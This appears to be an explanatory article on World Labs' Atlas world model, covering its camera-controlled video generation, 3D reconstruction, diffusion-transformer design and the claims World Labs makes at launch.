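# Atlas, the World Labs world model: camera-controlled video, 3D reconstruction and robot simulation

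## What is Atlas, and what did World Labs announce?

Atlas is a generative AI model that produces images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and lets users choose the exact camera position. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and three colleagues founded in 2024, announced it on 1 September 2026. The company calls Atlas a world model, meaning a model that represents an environment and predicts how it looks or changes, although the term has several meanings. A user might give Atlas three photographs of a house and garden, with the camera position for each, and ask for the view from above the roof, where none of the photographs was taken.

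In September, only partners selected by World Labs could use Atlas. The general release came on 12 November 2026, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*. *李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城* (Zhang, 2026) described a web application and a developer interface open to everyone.

World Labs' launch post, *Atlas* (2026), lists four kinds of data that the model can process: text, images, camera poses and depth maps. Video counts as a sequence of images. A camera pose is the position and orientation of a camera in 3D space. A depth map is an image that stores, for each pixel, the distance to the surface seen there. Each image and depth map comes with a pose that places it in 3D space. The list does not include sound or robot actions. The model outputs images, depth maps, up to a minute of video at 1440p (frames 1,440 pixels high) and explicit 3D scenes that other software can load.

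World Labs grouped Atlas's capabilities into four uses. In camera-controlled generation, the user supplies one or more images and a camera path, which is a sequence of camera poses over time, and Atlas generates the views along that path. Spatial reconstruction uses one to dozens of photographs of a real place to reconstruct it as new images or 3D geometry. "Space-time simulation" covers two different tasks. Atlas can freeze and re-film an event recorded by a few ordinary phones, or it can simulate a robot's surroundings by generating the colour and depth images that the robot's sensors would pick up as it moved. The remaining use is generating still images and 360-degree panoramas from text.

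World Labs calls Atlas an "omni model" because a single model does all four jobs. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it makes each output by removing noise in steps. World Labs reported that Atlas beat more specialised models at camera control and 3D reconstruction in comparisons the company set up.

The one-minute Atlas video that World Labs showed started from seven images, although SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs debuts Atlas, a world model showcase* (2026) says the model can generate up to a minute of consistent video from a single picture. Justin Johnson, a World Labs co-founder, gave the number in a thread that the user johnsutor (2026) opened on the technology forum Hacker News. He added that the seven images were unrelated until the team positioned them in space. Atlas does accept a single image, and the launch post includes scenes generated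 from one, but the long video needed more images and a good deal of human staging.

### Cameras, depth and splats

Much of what Atlas does comes down to a piece of textbook geometry: how a point in space ends up at a particular pixel of a photograph. The usual idealisation is the pinhole camera, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point and onto the image. For such a camera,

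λ (u, v, 1) = K (R X + t)

X is the point's position in the world, written as a column of three coordinates. R, a 3 × 3 rotation matrix, and t, a shift of three numbers, convert that position into the camera's own coordinates. Together they give the camera pose. K is a 3 × 3 matrix of the camera's own properties, mainly its focal length in pixels and the location of the image centre. On the left, u and v are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the pixel where the point appears (the bracket is also a column). λ is the point's depth, its distance from the camera along the camera's viewing direction.

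In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 2 metres ahead and half a metre to the right appears 1,000 × 0.5 / 2 = 250 pixels to the right of the centre. If the camera slides 20 centimetres to the right, the point is 30 centimetres to the side and appears at 150 pixels, a shift of 100. A second point that starts equally far to the right but 10 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels, from 50 to 30. Nearer points shift more, and a video model that gets these shifts wrong produces rooms that seem to bend as the camera moves through them.

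The same arithmetic explains why one photograph is much less informative than two. A photograph gives u and v but not the depth λ. All the points along a line of sight land on the same pixel, so a small chair close by and a large chair far away can produce identical pictures. With a second photograph from a known pose, normally only one depth puts the point at the right pixel in both. A model with only one photograph has to rely on what it learned in training, such as the usual size of chairs.

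A depth map gives the missing λ for every pixel, so a program can invert the formula and turn each pixel into a point in space. Combining the points from several photographs produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points that marks where surfaces lie.

All of this requires knowing the camera poses, and phone photos don't usually come with reliable ones. Johnson said in johnsutor's thread that pictures of the same space need some overlap, with the same object or part of the scene visible in several of them, so that software can predict the poses. Users can instead place the images by hand, which works better for invented scenes than for real ones.

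Novel view synthesis is the decades-old computer vision problem of producing the image a camera would capture from a position where no photograph was taken. World Labs regards Atlas as a major step towards solving it for sparse views, meaning a small number of photographs. Geometry alone is not enough, because moving the camera sideways reveals areas behind objects, and Atlas has to invent whatever the photographs don't show. In one of the company's examples, it generated a robot's back from a single image of the robot; in another, it added a lawn beside a swimming pool. World Labs acknowledges that these are only plausible guesses, and says of additional photographs that "the more it sees, the less it imagines".

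Whether Atlas reproduces the real building or a likely one therefore depends on how many photographs it was given and what they covered. Johnson also described a mode in which Atlas predicts depth for the pixels of the input images and leaves anything hidden from them blank instead of inventing it.

A point cloud shows where surfaces are, but up close it looks like separate dots. For scenes that people will look at, World Labs uses 3D Gaussian splats, which store a scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs that can be rendered quickly from any angle. Each blob has a centre, a size along three axes, an orientation, a colour and an opacity. To draw a view, the computer projects the blobs onto the image much as in the formula above, sorts them by depth and blends their colours. This doesn't require running a large neural network, so an ordinary device can display the scene. According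 to the launch post, Atlas fills the remaining gaps in the point cloud and turns it into a complete splat scene.

Splats have no hard surface for a ball to bounce off or a game character to stand on, so a scene that looks right still needs an extra step, such as conversion to a mesh (a surface made of triangles), before a physics engine can use it. One commenter in johnsutor's thread called Atlas "completely useless" for laying out video-game levels for this reason. That was too harsh even at the time, since software for converting splats into meshes already existed, as another commenter pointed out. World Labs now includes a converter among its own Atlas tools.

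### Images and panoramas from text

Image generation gets the least space in the announcement, and World Labs says it is not the model's primary focus. The company describes Atlas as a capable image generator that follows complex prompts, produces legible text in images and covers a wide range of visual styles. It supports this with sample images. The launch post's two quantitative evaluations cover camera control and 3D reconstruction, so it gives no figures for comparing Atlas with dedicated image generators.

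Atlas's text-to-image feature makes more sense as the first step in building an imaginary place. The process needs a starting picture, which users of World Labs' earlier software often made with another company's image generator. Atlas can create that picture from a written description, then generate new views of the same place.

The panoramas that Atlas generates from text or an image serve the same purpose. A 360-degree panorama shows what is visible in every direction from one point, so it determines how a whole room looks, including the wall behind the viewer. But it contains little information about depth. Turning a camera in place changes R in the projection formula but not the camera's position, so near and distant objects don't shift relative to each other as they would if the camera moved sideways. To let a viewer walk around inside a panorama, a model still has to estimate how far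 away everything is.

### World Labs and Marble

The founders had worked on these problems for years before Atlas. Li, a professor at Stanford University, directed its AI laboratory and co-founded its Institute for Human-Centered AI. *Investing in World Labs*, by the venture capital firm a16z, which has a stake in World Labs, introduces the other three. Johnson earned his doctorate in Li's laboratory and became a professor at the University of Michigan. Ben Mildenhall created neural radiance fields (NeRF), a method that trains a neural network on photographs of one scene until it can render that scene from new positions. Christoph Lassner worked on Pulsar, a rendering system that predates Gaussian splatting. Atlas attempts view synthesis with one large general model, whereas NeRF needed new training for each scene.

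World Labs had raised about $230 million by the start of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). On 18 February, World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia. Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026) reported that the design-software company Autodesk invested $200 million of that and became an adviser. World Labs did not disclose a valuation. In September, World Labs (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement to become part of AMD.

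The company's first product was Marble, which generates persistent 3D worlds, meaning worlds that don't change as a user explores them. World Labs opened a limited trial in September 2025 and released Marble to the public on 12 November 2025, exactly a year before the general release of Atlas. In *Generating Bigger and Better Worlds*, which accompanied the trial, the company promised that users could explore these worlds with no time limit and without anything changing shape.

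Marble accepts text, images, video or a rough 3D layout. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) also describes tools for editing an existing world by removing an object, restyling a kitchen or extending the scene into a region the user selects. Users can also join several worlds into a larger one. An experimental mode named Chisel lets them lay out walls and furniture as boxes and planes, then describe the style in words. They can export finished worlds as splats, video or triangle meshes, with a detailed mesh for display and a crude one for simulating collisions.

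In January 2026 the company made Marble available to other companies' software. A developer sends text, one or more images, a panorama or a video to the World API and later receives a navigable 3D world. World Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) lists early customers including Fenestra, whose users turn architectural sketches into spaces that clients can walk through. Another is Preview, a filmmaking workspace where directors explore a generated set, look for a camera angle and capture stills from it. World Labs also promoted the API to robotics researchers, who can load the worlds into standard simulators such as MuJoCo and Nvidia's Isaac Sim. So there was demand for choosing camera positions in generated worlds, and for using such worlds in robotics, well before Atlas.

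Marble produces a finished 3D scene and renders every view from it, so a chair behind the viewer will still be there when the viewer turns around. Atlas can generate frames without a stored scene. Johnson wrote in johnsutor's thread that many of the launch results have no explicit 3D representation underneath, and that keeping the scene consistent without one was a main goal of the model. Atlas then has to maintain that consistency each time it generates a frame, and it can fail. But the frames are free of the limits of splats, and a user who wants a fixed scene can still ask for one.

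Atlas also builds on RTFM, a research model World Labs showed in October 2025 that generated video in real time as a user moved through a scene. Rubloff writes in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that RTFM made each new frame directly from earlier frames, without explicit geometry, whereas Atlas also works with depth maps and can output its worlds as point clouds or splats. RTFM already attached a pose to each frame, and World Labs explained that these posed frames served as the model's memory of the place. Atlas combines posed frames with the kind of 3D output that Marble's customers were used to.

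At launch, World Labs presented Atlas more as the technology behind its products than as a product itself. It said Atlas would power future versions of Marble, which is straightforward because the two share a splat format. But by November, World Labs had released Atlas under its own name with its own web application. Chisel, which began as a mode of Marble, is now one of the Atlas tools.

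## How does Atlas work?

World Labs describes Atlas as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer". Atlas treats every job as a sequence of items, most of them with a position in space, and generates the missing last item by turning random noise into an image that fits the rest. World Labs explains each of the four words in only a few sentences, but other groups have published much more detailed descriptions of models with similar parts, which show how such a system can operate.

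### Every task is a sequence

"Multimodal" means one network handles several types of data. Atlas accepts text, images, camera poses and depth maps. "Autoregressive" means the network produces a sequence one element at a time, and each new element depends on the earlier ones. A chatbot does this with fragments of words, while an element in Atlas can be a whole image.

Suppose a user has two photographs of a kitchen and wants to see the room from the doorway. The sequence is

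(photo 1, pose 1), (photo 2, pose 2), (pose 3, ?)

Poses 1 and 2 record where the camera was for each photograph, and pose 3 is the doorway. Atlas first encodes the photographs and their poses into a context, which is the information available to the network while it generates. It then puts random noise in the empty slot and removes the noise in steps, using the context each time, until the slot holds an image of the kitchen from pose 3. That image joins the sequence. If the user now wants the view from the window, Atlas works from

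(photo 1, pose 1), (photo 2, pose 2), (image 3, pose 3), (pose 4, ?)

If neither photograph shows the wall beside the fridge, Atlas might put a clock there in image 3. Image 4 should then have the same clock, because image 3 is now in the context. Mistakes carry over in the same way. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InSpatio-WorldFM*, warn that small spatial errors in video models can accumulate until the structure of the scene drifts, and any model that reuses its own images runs a similar risk. Their model, an open-source relative of World Labs' RTFM, generates each frame independently of the others, using a reference image and a point cloud.

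World Labs also adds generated images to the context on purpose. For some scenes in the real-time demo described in World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), the team started with a single picture and had Atlas generate more views around it. The team then added these views to the context, so the rest of the scene already existed when a user began to explore.

World Labs calls a context made of items with poses a "spatial context". An ordinary video model uses a frame's position in the sequence to place it in time, while Atlas uses an image's pose to place it in space, so users can put a picture anywhere they like. World Labs demonstrated this by placing pairs of unrelated images some distance apart. Atlas generated doorways, hallways and nooks to connect them.

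Other tasks change only what comes before the gap and what goes into it. World Labs has not published the exact layouts, but its descriptions imply something like this:

| Task | Given | Generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image from text | A written description | An image |
| Video along a camera path | One or more images with poses, then the poses on the path | An image for each pose on the path |
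| Depth estimation | An image with its pose | A depth map at the same pose |
| Simulated robot sensors | Images of a building with poses, then the poses of the robot's camera | An image and a depth map for each robot pose |

Many video models instead remove noise from all the frames of a clip together. Each frame can then influence the frames before and after it, but the user can't see any frame until the model has processed the whole clip at every step. Shen and colleagues say this design causes the delay that makes such models awkward to use interactively. A model that finishes one frame before starting the next can respond when the user turns the camera.

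### From noise to an image

Atlas uses a version of diffusion called rectified flow. A language model can choose its next word fragment from a fixed list, but images have no such list because they consist of millions of numbers that can vary continuously. Diffusion models instead learn to convert noise into images.

Training starts with a real image x₀ and a block of random noise ε of the same size, with each number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The training program mixes the two:

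x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

When t = 0 the result is the clean image, and when t = 1 it is pure noise. In between, x_t moves along a straight line from one to the other. Its velocity, meaning its rate of change as t increases, is the same all the way along:

dx_t/dt = ε − x₀

The network receives the noisy mixture x_t, the value of t and the context c, and has to predict this velocity. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average squared error:

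L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀) ‖²

Here v_θ is the network's prediction and E is an average over training images, noise and values of t. World Labs names the method but doesn't give a formula, so this is the standard one. In *CamCanvas*, Chen and Ding (2026) adapted a camera-controlled video model using the same mixture and a squared-error loss on velocity, with weights that depend on t.

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and works backwards. At each step it moves a small distance Δ against the predicted velocity:

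x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · v_θ(x_t, t, c)

With N equal steps, Δ is 1/N. Each step runs the network once, so ten steps take roughly five times as much computation as two.

One step would be enough if the network could predict the velocity exactly. But at t = 1 it has only noise and the context, and many different images may fit that context. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then based on the average of those images, which is usually blurry.

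A single pixel shows how extra steps help. Suppose it lies in a part of the room that no photograph covers, and is equally likely to be white (1) or black (−1). If the starting noise value is 1, a perfectly trained network using one step gives 0, a mid-grey that is certainly wrong. With two steps it gives 0.76, and with four it gives 1.00, which is white. If the starting value is −1, the same process ends at black.

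After the first step, the half-finished pixel is slightly closer to one colour, and the model uses it to make the next prediction. The starting noise therefore determines which of the plausible images the model produces, and further steps sharpen it. This suggests that cutting steps should reduce quality least where the photographs already determine a pixel's colour, because there are few plausible colours to average.

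Shen and colleagues saw this trade-off in practice. Their model recovered coarse structure from pure noise in one step but had trouble with fine detail. A second step made the details noticeably sharper, as long as the first had removed most of the noise. They got down to two steps by using distillation, which trains a fast network to match the output of a slower one.

World Labs says Atlas "can make use of" techniques including distillation, classifier-free guidance and a shifted noise schedule. Classifier-free guidance compares predictions made with and without the user's inputs and exaggerates the difference, so the result follows the inputs more closely. A shifted noise schedule changes how much work happens at high noise levels, where the overall layout takes shape. Shen and colleagues trained their model more often at those levels so it would learn stable geometry before texture. World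 Labs hasn't said which of these methods the released Atlas uses, or how many steps it takes.

Users can therefore partly control how fast Atlas runs. In johnsutor's Hacker News thread, Justin Johnson wrote that generation time varies with image resolution, context size, hardware and the number of denoising steps. He suggested that users try out ideas in a quick, semi-interactive mode and use a longer run for the final version. Two months later, World Labs released a demo of a faster variant that streams up to 15 frames a second from cloud GPUs. The company credits heavy optimisation but does not explain how it was done.

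### Latents, attention and the cache

Atlas is a latent diffusion model. An encoder first compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. Atlas removes noise from that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. (The encoder and decoder are the two halves of a network called a variational autoencoder, or VAE.) Atlas works on the latent because a widescreen 1440p frame has about 3.7 million pixels, and processing each one at every step would take a lot of computation. In the formulas above, x₀ is therefore a compressed image.

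Some VAEs compress time as well. In Wan2.2-5B, the video model that Chen and Ding adapted, the first frame gets its own latent and each later group of four frames shares one. World Labs hasn't said how much Atlas compresses its images.

The "transformer" in the description is the network that predicts the velocity. It works on small pieces of the latent called tokens, and its main operation, attention, lets tokens exchange information. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The network compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, then combines their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys best match the query. In the kitchen example, a token in the unfinished doorway view can collect information from the tokens in photo 1 that show the same cupboard.

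The keys and values of finished images don't need to change while the model generates a new image, so the program can compute them once and store them. This technique, called KV-caching, also speeds up chatbots. With 20 images in the context and 30 denoising steps, caching lets the program run those 20 images through the network once instead of 30 times. The program still has to compare the new image with everything in the cache at every step, so a larger context requires more computation.

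World Labs says Atlas can use KV-caching and other methods developed for serving language models, such as routing a request to a server that already holds the relevant cache. It also argues that transformers suit modern hardware because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications.

World Labs trained Atlas from scratch because it judged that its goals required a different design from standard language and video models. Researchers with smaller budgets usually adapt an existing model. For example, Shen and colleagues started from the image generator PixArt-Σ, and Chen and Ding kept Wan2.2-5B frozen and trained a small add-on.

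### How a network can use a camera pose

A pose consists of a rotation R and a shift t (not the noise level t above). The network needs both in a form that it can combine with its tokens. Shen and colleagues tried three of the published methods for doing this.

The simplest way to give the model the camera pose is to pass the numbers in the rotation R and translation t through a small learned network and add the result to the image's tokens. This method has no built-in geometry, so the model has to learn from examples how a given rotation affects a patch in the top left corner.

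Another method gives every patch the coordinates of its own line of sight. In the pinhole formula, a camera's centre is o = −Rᵀt, and the ray through pixel (u, v) points in the direction

d ∝ Rᵀ K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)

where Rᵀ is the transpose of R, which reverses the rotation, and the program scales d to length 1. The patch then receives six numbers, known as Plücker coordinates:

(o × d, d)

Here × is the vector cross product. Moving o any distance s along the ray doesn't change this product, because (o + s d) × d = o × d. The six numbers therefore identify the line regardless of where the camera is on it.

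For a camera at the origin looking straight ahead, the central patch has d = (0, 0, 1) and o × d = (0, 0, 0). If the camera slides 20 centimetres to the right, d stays the same and o × d becomes (0, −0.2, 0). If it turns on the spot instead, d changes and o × d stays at zero. The coordinates distinguish sliding from turning, which is useful because only sliding reveals depth.

Plücker coordinates do depend on where someone decided to put the origin, although that decision has no effect on what a camera sees. A relative encoding removes this dependence. The method called PRoPE builds the cameras into attention itself. For a token in image i and a token in image j, Chen and Ding write the matching score as

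qᵢᵀ (Pᵢ Pⱼ⁻¹) kⱼ

where qᵢ is the query and kⱼ the key. Pᵢ is a 4 × 4 matrix that combines K, R and t for camera i, and the product Pᵢ Pⱼ⁻¹ converts from camera j's view of space to camera i's. If someone moves the origin, every P becomes P G for the same matrix G. The product is then Pᵢ G G⁻¹ Pⱼ⁻¹, which equals Pᵢ Pⱼ⁻¹ as before. Only the relation between the two cameras counts.

Shen and colleagues chose PRoPE for their model because it led to the fastest learning and the steadiest camera control of the three methods. This is one team's result with one fairly small model. World Labs has not said which method Atlas uses or whether the company developed its own. It says only that camera geometry is a "native input type".

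Some competing models don't use camera poses as input. Johnson compared Atlas with one of them, Google's Genie 3, an interactive world model that takes keyboard commands. Genie 3 has to learn how key presses, the state of the world and the resulting pixels relate, he wrote, and its users have no clear way to shape the world beyond the starting image and text prompt. With poses as input, users can place a second image across the room and generate the view from any point between the two. Johnson was describing a rival's product, but the two models do differ in what users can specify.

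### RTFM and context juggling

World Labs had developed much of this design before Atlas. Its October 2025 research model, RTFM, was already an autoregressive diffusion transformer. The company wanted RTFM to run at interactive speed on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and to keep a world stable however long someone explored it.

World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) explains why that was hard. The company estimates that an ordinary video architecture would have to produce more than 100,000 tokens a second for interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second. An hour at that rate comes to 360 million tokens, and the model would need to attend to a very large share of them to keep the world consistent. Each new frame adds to the context for the next, so the computation per frame keeps rising.

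One remedy is to keep only recent frames, but the model then loses what the earlier frames showed. According to *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (2025), this is why video models often fail to reproduce a scene when the camera returns to it.

RTFM chose frames by location instead of age. For each new view, it retrieved stored frames with nearby poses. World Labs calls this "context juggling". When a user left the kitchen and climbed the stairs, the context contained frames from the staircase. If the user returned to the kitchen an hour later, RTFM retrieved the old kitchen frames, and the context was no larger than at the start.

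RTFM was designed to give each frame a position in three-dimensional space, but it didn't need an explicit model of any object's shape. World Labs describes it as a "learned renderer". A conventional renderer draws a stored 3D model using hand-written rules for light and materials. RTFM had only the keys and values of its input frames, and it learned from video to reproduce reflections and shadows.

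Shen and colleagues complained that World Labs provided few technical details about RTFM. For example, the company didn't explain how the program decides which frames are nearby for context juggling. Distance alone would be a poor guide, since two cameras half a metre apart can be on opposite sides of a wall. In a standard autoregressive transformer, changing which frames are selected would also mean recomputing part of the cache, because a frame's stored keys and values depend on the frames before it. World Labs may have found a way to avoid this, but it hasn't described one.

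Retrieving the right frames may not be enough either. Chen and Ding tested whether video models could return to a place they had generated earlier. They moved the camera away, commanded it to jump back, and measured the angle between the first view and the view on return. On 90° jumps, Wan2.2-5B, which keeps only a window of recent frames, was off by a median of 70°. HY-WorldPlay, which retrieves stored views, was off by 81.4°.

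They explain that a retrieved view comes from a different pose, so the model still has to work out what the requested view looks like. They fixed this by storing the generated scene as a panorama, or as a point cloud if the camera changes position. For each new view, their program draws the stored scene from the requested pose and gives the model that picture as a guide. This cut the median error to 0.2°.

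These results don't apply directly to World Labs' models, which the main comparison did not include. World Labs trained RTFM to produce a view from a new pose given images from other poses, the skill that Chen and Ding found missing in other models. Still, retrieving old frames is not enough to support World Labs' promise that "the world will never be forgotten", because the model also has to use those frames correctly.

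### What Atlas adds

Atlas is much larger than RTFM and was trained on "orders of magnitude more data", though World Labs gives no absolute figures for model size or training data. The company says it designed RTFM mainly to fill in views between existing ones. Atlas can start from a single image or a text caption and generate the rest of the scene.

The bigger design change is that Atlas treats a depth map as an element like any other, so it can be part of the input or the output. In World Labs' scene-building app, Viewfinder, each new frame comes with both colour and depth, which lets the app show users the space as they build it. Depth also lets Atlas output explicit 3D scenes, which RTFM did not do.

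Depth could also help when the camera returns to an earlier place. A program could store the points that Atlas generates and draw them from each new camera pose, much as Chen and Ding do. World Labs hasn't said whether Atlas does anything like this, and Johnson's comments suggest that many of the launch videos were made without it.

Explicit geometry causes problems of its own. Shen and colleagues guided their model with two inputs for each new view, a reference image and a point cloud rendered from the requested pose. When they supplied both from the start of training, the model relied on the point cloud and made little use of the reference image, which held the fine detail. They had to start with the image alone, add the point cloud gradually and later hide it at random. Errors in the estimated depths and poses also made some views inconsistent, so they finished by training briefly on computer-generated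 scenes, whose depths and poses are known exactly. Atlas takes in depth differently, as an element with a pose, and World Labs hasn't reported whether similar problems arose.

### The limit on context

Atlas can use only a limited number of images at once. In johnsutor's thread, one commenter imagined tagging every photograph ever taken with its position and direction, then feeding them all to Atlas to get a 3D model of the whole world. keunhong, who introduced themselves as the Atlas project lead, replied that context length limits Atlas much as it limits language and video models. They added that images tagged with position and direction make the context easier to manage, and that "clever context management" might make such a model possible.

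World Labs says Atlas can use "over a hundred" input images, which is plenty for a house, but doesn't give a maximum. A one-minute video at 24 frames a second has 1,440 frames, so it seems unlikely that Atlas keeps every earlier frame in context until the end. The company attributes its long videos to combining camera movement with "spatial context management".

Dividing a large place among many contexts can lead to inconsistencies that better retrieval can't entirely prevent. Suppose a user photographs a house from the front and the back, and Atlas generates the hallway twice, once from each set of photographs. If neither context contains the other's images, nothing ensures that the two hallways match. A person or a program has to detect that both views cover the same space and put one of them in the context before Atlas generates the other.

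## How does Atlas make video along a chosen camera path?

A video from Atlas depends heavily on the images and camera poses the user picks. For the one-minute video World Labs showed at launch, people did much of the work before the model generated anything.

### The one-minute video

World Labs' *Introducing Atlas* (2026), a thread the company posted on X the same day as the launch post, confirms Justin Johnson's figure of seven reference images for the video. The launch post says only that the video came from "a small number of reference images".

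The team began with seven unrelated pictures and gave each one a pose, meaning a camera position and orientation. Unlike photographs of a real house, these pictures have no correct arrangement, so the team had to invent one. A pose takes three numbers each for position and orientation, so seven pictures take 42. Moving or turning the whole arrangement makes no difference, which leaves 36 to choose. If one picture shows a kitchen and the next a beach, their poses must also be far enough apart for Atlas to generate a believable transition.

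The team then designed the camera path by hand. Every frame needs its own pose, and a one-minute video has too many frames to set each one individually. People usually place a few key cameras and let software calculate the poses between them. An illustration in World Labs' post about its real-time demo shows a user doing this with four cameras in a living room. If two key cameras are 3 metres apart and the move takes two seconds, the camera advances 6.25 centimetres per frame at 24 frames a second.

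Finally, Atlas generated the frames. Johnson wrote in johnsutor's thread that the team had prompted the model to interpolate between the seven images along the path. When the camera is close to an image, that image determines most of the view, but halfway between two images Atlas has to make up a place that connects them. World Labs hasn't said which images Atlas used at each point, how long the video took to generate or how many attempts the team made.

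The finished video is 1440p. World Labs compressed the other videos on the launch page to make it load faster, so only this one gives a fair idea of Atlas's full image quality.

World Labs' summary says Atlas takes "one or more images" and generates "up to 1 minute of video at 1440p", but the launch demonstrations don't include a one-minute video made from a single image. SiliconANGLE's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs debuts Atlas* (2026) says one picture is enough for a full minute, probably because the summary gives the minimum input and maximum output in the same sentence. The other clips in that part of World Labs' post started from one to six images and also followed camera paths designed by hand.

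A user might still get a minute of video from one photograph by first having Atlas generate extra reference views, as World Labs did for some scenes in its real-time demo. The photograph would then determine only a small part of the video, and the rest would depend on the generated views.

World Labs also generated videos along several paths through the same scene, and says the scene stays consistent no matter how often the path changes. This is most plausible for areas that the input images cover, since separate runs could invent different versions of the rest.

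### How precise is "pixel-perfect"?

World Labs describes Atlas's camera control as "pixel-perfect". Taken literally, this would mean every point in the scene appears at exactly the pixel given by the pinhole formula.

A widescreen 1440p frame is 2,560 pixels wide. If the camera has a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees, its focal length in pixels is

f = (2560 / 2) / tan 30° ≈ 2,217

Suppose the camera pans by 1 degree, which means it turns sideways without changing position. A point at the centre of the frame moves by

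f × tan 1° ≈ 39 pixels

Points near the edge move by about 51 pixels, because a flat image stretches things towards its edges. The movement doesn't depend on how far away a point is, so anyone with the original photograph can calculate where each visible point should go and check whether Atlas put it there.

If the camera instead slides sideways by a distance d, a point at depth λ moves by

f × d / λ

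When the camera slides 10 centimetres, a point 5 metres away moves by about 44 pixels and a point 50 metres away by about 4. If a model moved both by 20 pixels, each frame might look fine on its own, but the video would look like a flat photograph sliding past.

Accuracy to one pixel is a very high standard. The camera's direction can be off by about 0.026 degrees, or its sideways position by about 2 millimetres for a point 5 metres away. An error of half a degree, which many viewers wouldn't notice, moves the centre of the picture by 19 pixels.

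A single input image also doesn't determine the scale of the scene. If every distance in the scene doubles and the camera moves twice as far, the pictures come out the same, so the photograph can't establish how far points should shift in the image when the camera moves 10 centimetres. If Atlas estimates that the 5-metre point is 6 metres away, it will move the point by 37 pixels instead of 44. The video can be internally consistent and still be wrong about the real room. Several photographs with known poses solve this, because the distances between the cameras set the scale.

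Users can give Atlas an exact camera pose for each frame, so "pixel-perfect" fairly describes what they can specify. Whether Atlas follows those poses to the pixel is much less clear, because World Labs hasn't published an error in pixels or degrees. In its own evaluation, World Labs asked people which of two videos followed the intended path better. Those comparisons can rank models but can't detect an error of a few pixels.

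### When things in the scene move

The calculations above assume that nothing in the scene moves. World Labs' video-reframing examples avoid this problem by recreating "bullet time", an effect in which the camera seems to fly around a frozen moment. The makers of the 1999 film *The Matrix* made the effect famous by surrounding actors with more than a hundred still cameras. For the Atlas examples, a few World Labs engineers and researchers used three to five phones and action cameras, with tripods and clamps that fitted in a backpack.

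World Labs doesn't explain the procedure in detail, but the basic idea follows from how Atlas uses images. Three to five cameras record the event from different positions, so the frames they capture at the same moment are like photographs of a motionless scene. Atlas can then generate views from places where there was no camera, as it would for an empty room.

The frames need to come from the same moment. If two phones record 30 frames a second without being synchronised, their closest frames can be up to a sixtieth of a second apart. A ball travelling at 6 metres a second moves 10 centimetres in that time. If the ball is 5 metres from the camera in the example above, that is again about 44 pixels, so the two frames would show the ball at different positions in the scene.

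A commenter called modeless in johnsutor's thread noticed that time always seemed to freeze while the camera moved, and that the videos returned to a real camera's view before the action resumed. Modeless wondered whether Atlas had trouble keeping a scene consistent over time. If the observation is right, the parts with action may be little more than the original footage, with Atlas supplying the frozen parts.

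Johnson replied that Atlas can handle some motion. He pointed to cars driving through a New York made of candy and to waves near the end of the one-minute video. But he said the company planned to improve how Atlas handles motion.

Both of his examples are fairly easy, because viewers can't tell exactly where a wave should be two seconds later, and a car that leaves the frame doesn't have to come back. It would be harder to handle someone picking up a cup while the camera points elsewhere. When the camera returns, an earlier image in the context still shows the table correctly but includes a cup that is no longer there. A pose records where a picture was taken but not when, and World Labs hasn't explained how Atlas deals with such conflicts.

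### Frameboy, the real-time version

World Labs says Atlas can take from tens of seconds to several minutes to make a video, so users who plan a camera path in advance have to wait to see whether it works. This wait makes people cautious about experimenting. On 5 November 2026, the company released Frameboy, a research preview that lets users steer the camera live in a web browser.

Frameboy starts with a scene whose images and poses are already in the model's context. As the user moves the camera, a faster variant of Atlas running on cloud GPUs generates the view from each new position and streams it to the browser.

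Frameboy runs at up to 15 frames a second, while films normally run at 24. If a user with a 60-degree view turns at 30 degrees a second, the picture shifts by about 3% of its width between frames, so fast turns will look somewhat jerky. World Labs doesn't give the delay between a user's command and the new view. It also doesn't give Frameboy's resolution, which may not match the 1440p figure for Atlas videos.

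The company doesn't name the hardware either, saying only that Frameboy needs a powerful GPU server. RTFM ran on a single H100, but World Labs doesn't promise that Frameboy will. It acknowledges that Frameboy is expensive compared with rendering on the user's own device. Each session needs a cloud GPU to generate frames for as long as the user explores.

World Labs says the faster variant is still "excellent" at view synthesis, but the company hasn't published a comparison with the slower version. Users therefore know that they get a lower frame rate and pay for more computing, but they don't know how much image quality or camera accuracy they lose.

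Frameboy offers only scenes prepared by World Labs. Viewfinder has the same live view and lets users build scenes from their own images. World Labs now also promotes Viewfinder as a tool for rendering video along a camera path, so users can look around a scene live before choosing the path for the final video.

### Other systems for long videos

*SPARC* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, announced in November 2026, that makes minute-long videos from a single image, a text prompt and a camera path. The frames are 832 × 480, about a ninth as many pixels as a 1440p frame.

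SPARC adapts Wan2.1, an existing video model, and generates 72 frames at a time. It stores each finished frame with its camera pose and an estimated depth map. Before generating the next group, it uses the depth maps to find earlier frames that show the areas the camera is about to see.

It then matches individual parts of those frames. Suppose the camera returns to a door it passed 40 seconds earlier. The tokens for the door in the new frames can use information only from the matching parts of the old frames and from new frames close to them in time. Tokens for areas the camera has never seen can use everything, because the model has to invent them.

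To test whether these restrictions helped, Yang and colleagues trained a version with ordinary attention and an added module for camera poses. In the examples they inspected, only 0.4% to 1.3% of this version's attention to old frames went to the matching areas. Its path error was 0.279, compared with 0.018 for the full system. Biasing ordinary attention toward the matching areas, without blocking anything else, reduced the error to 0.039.

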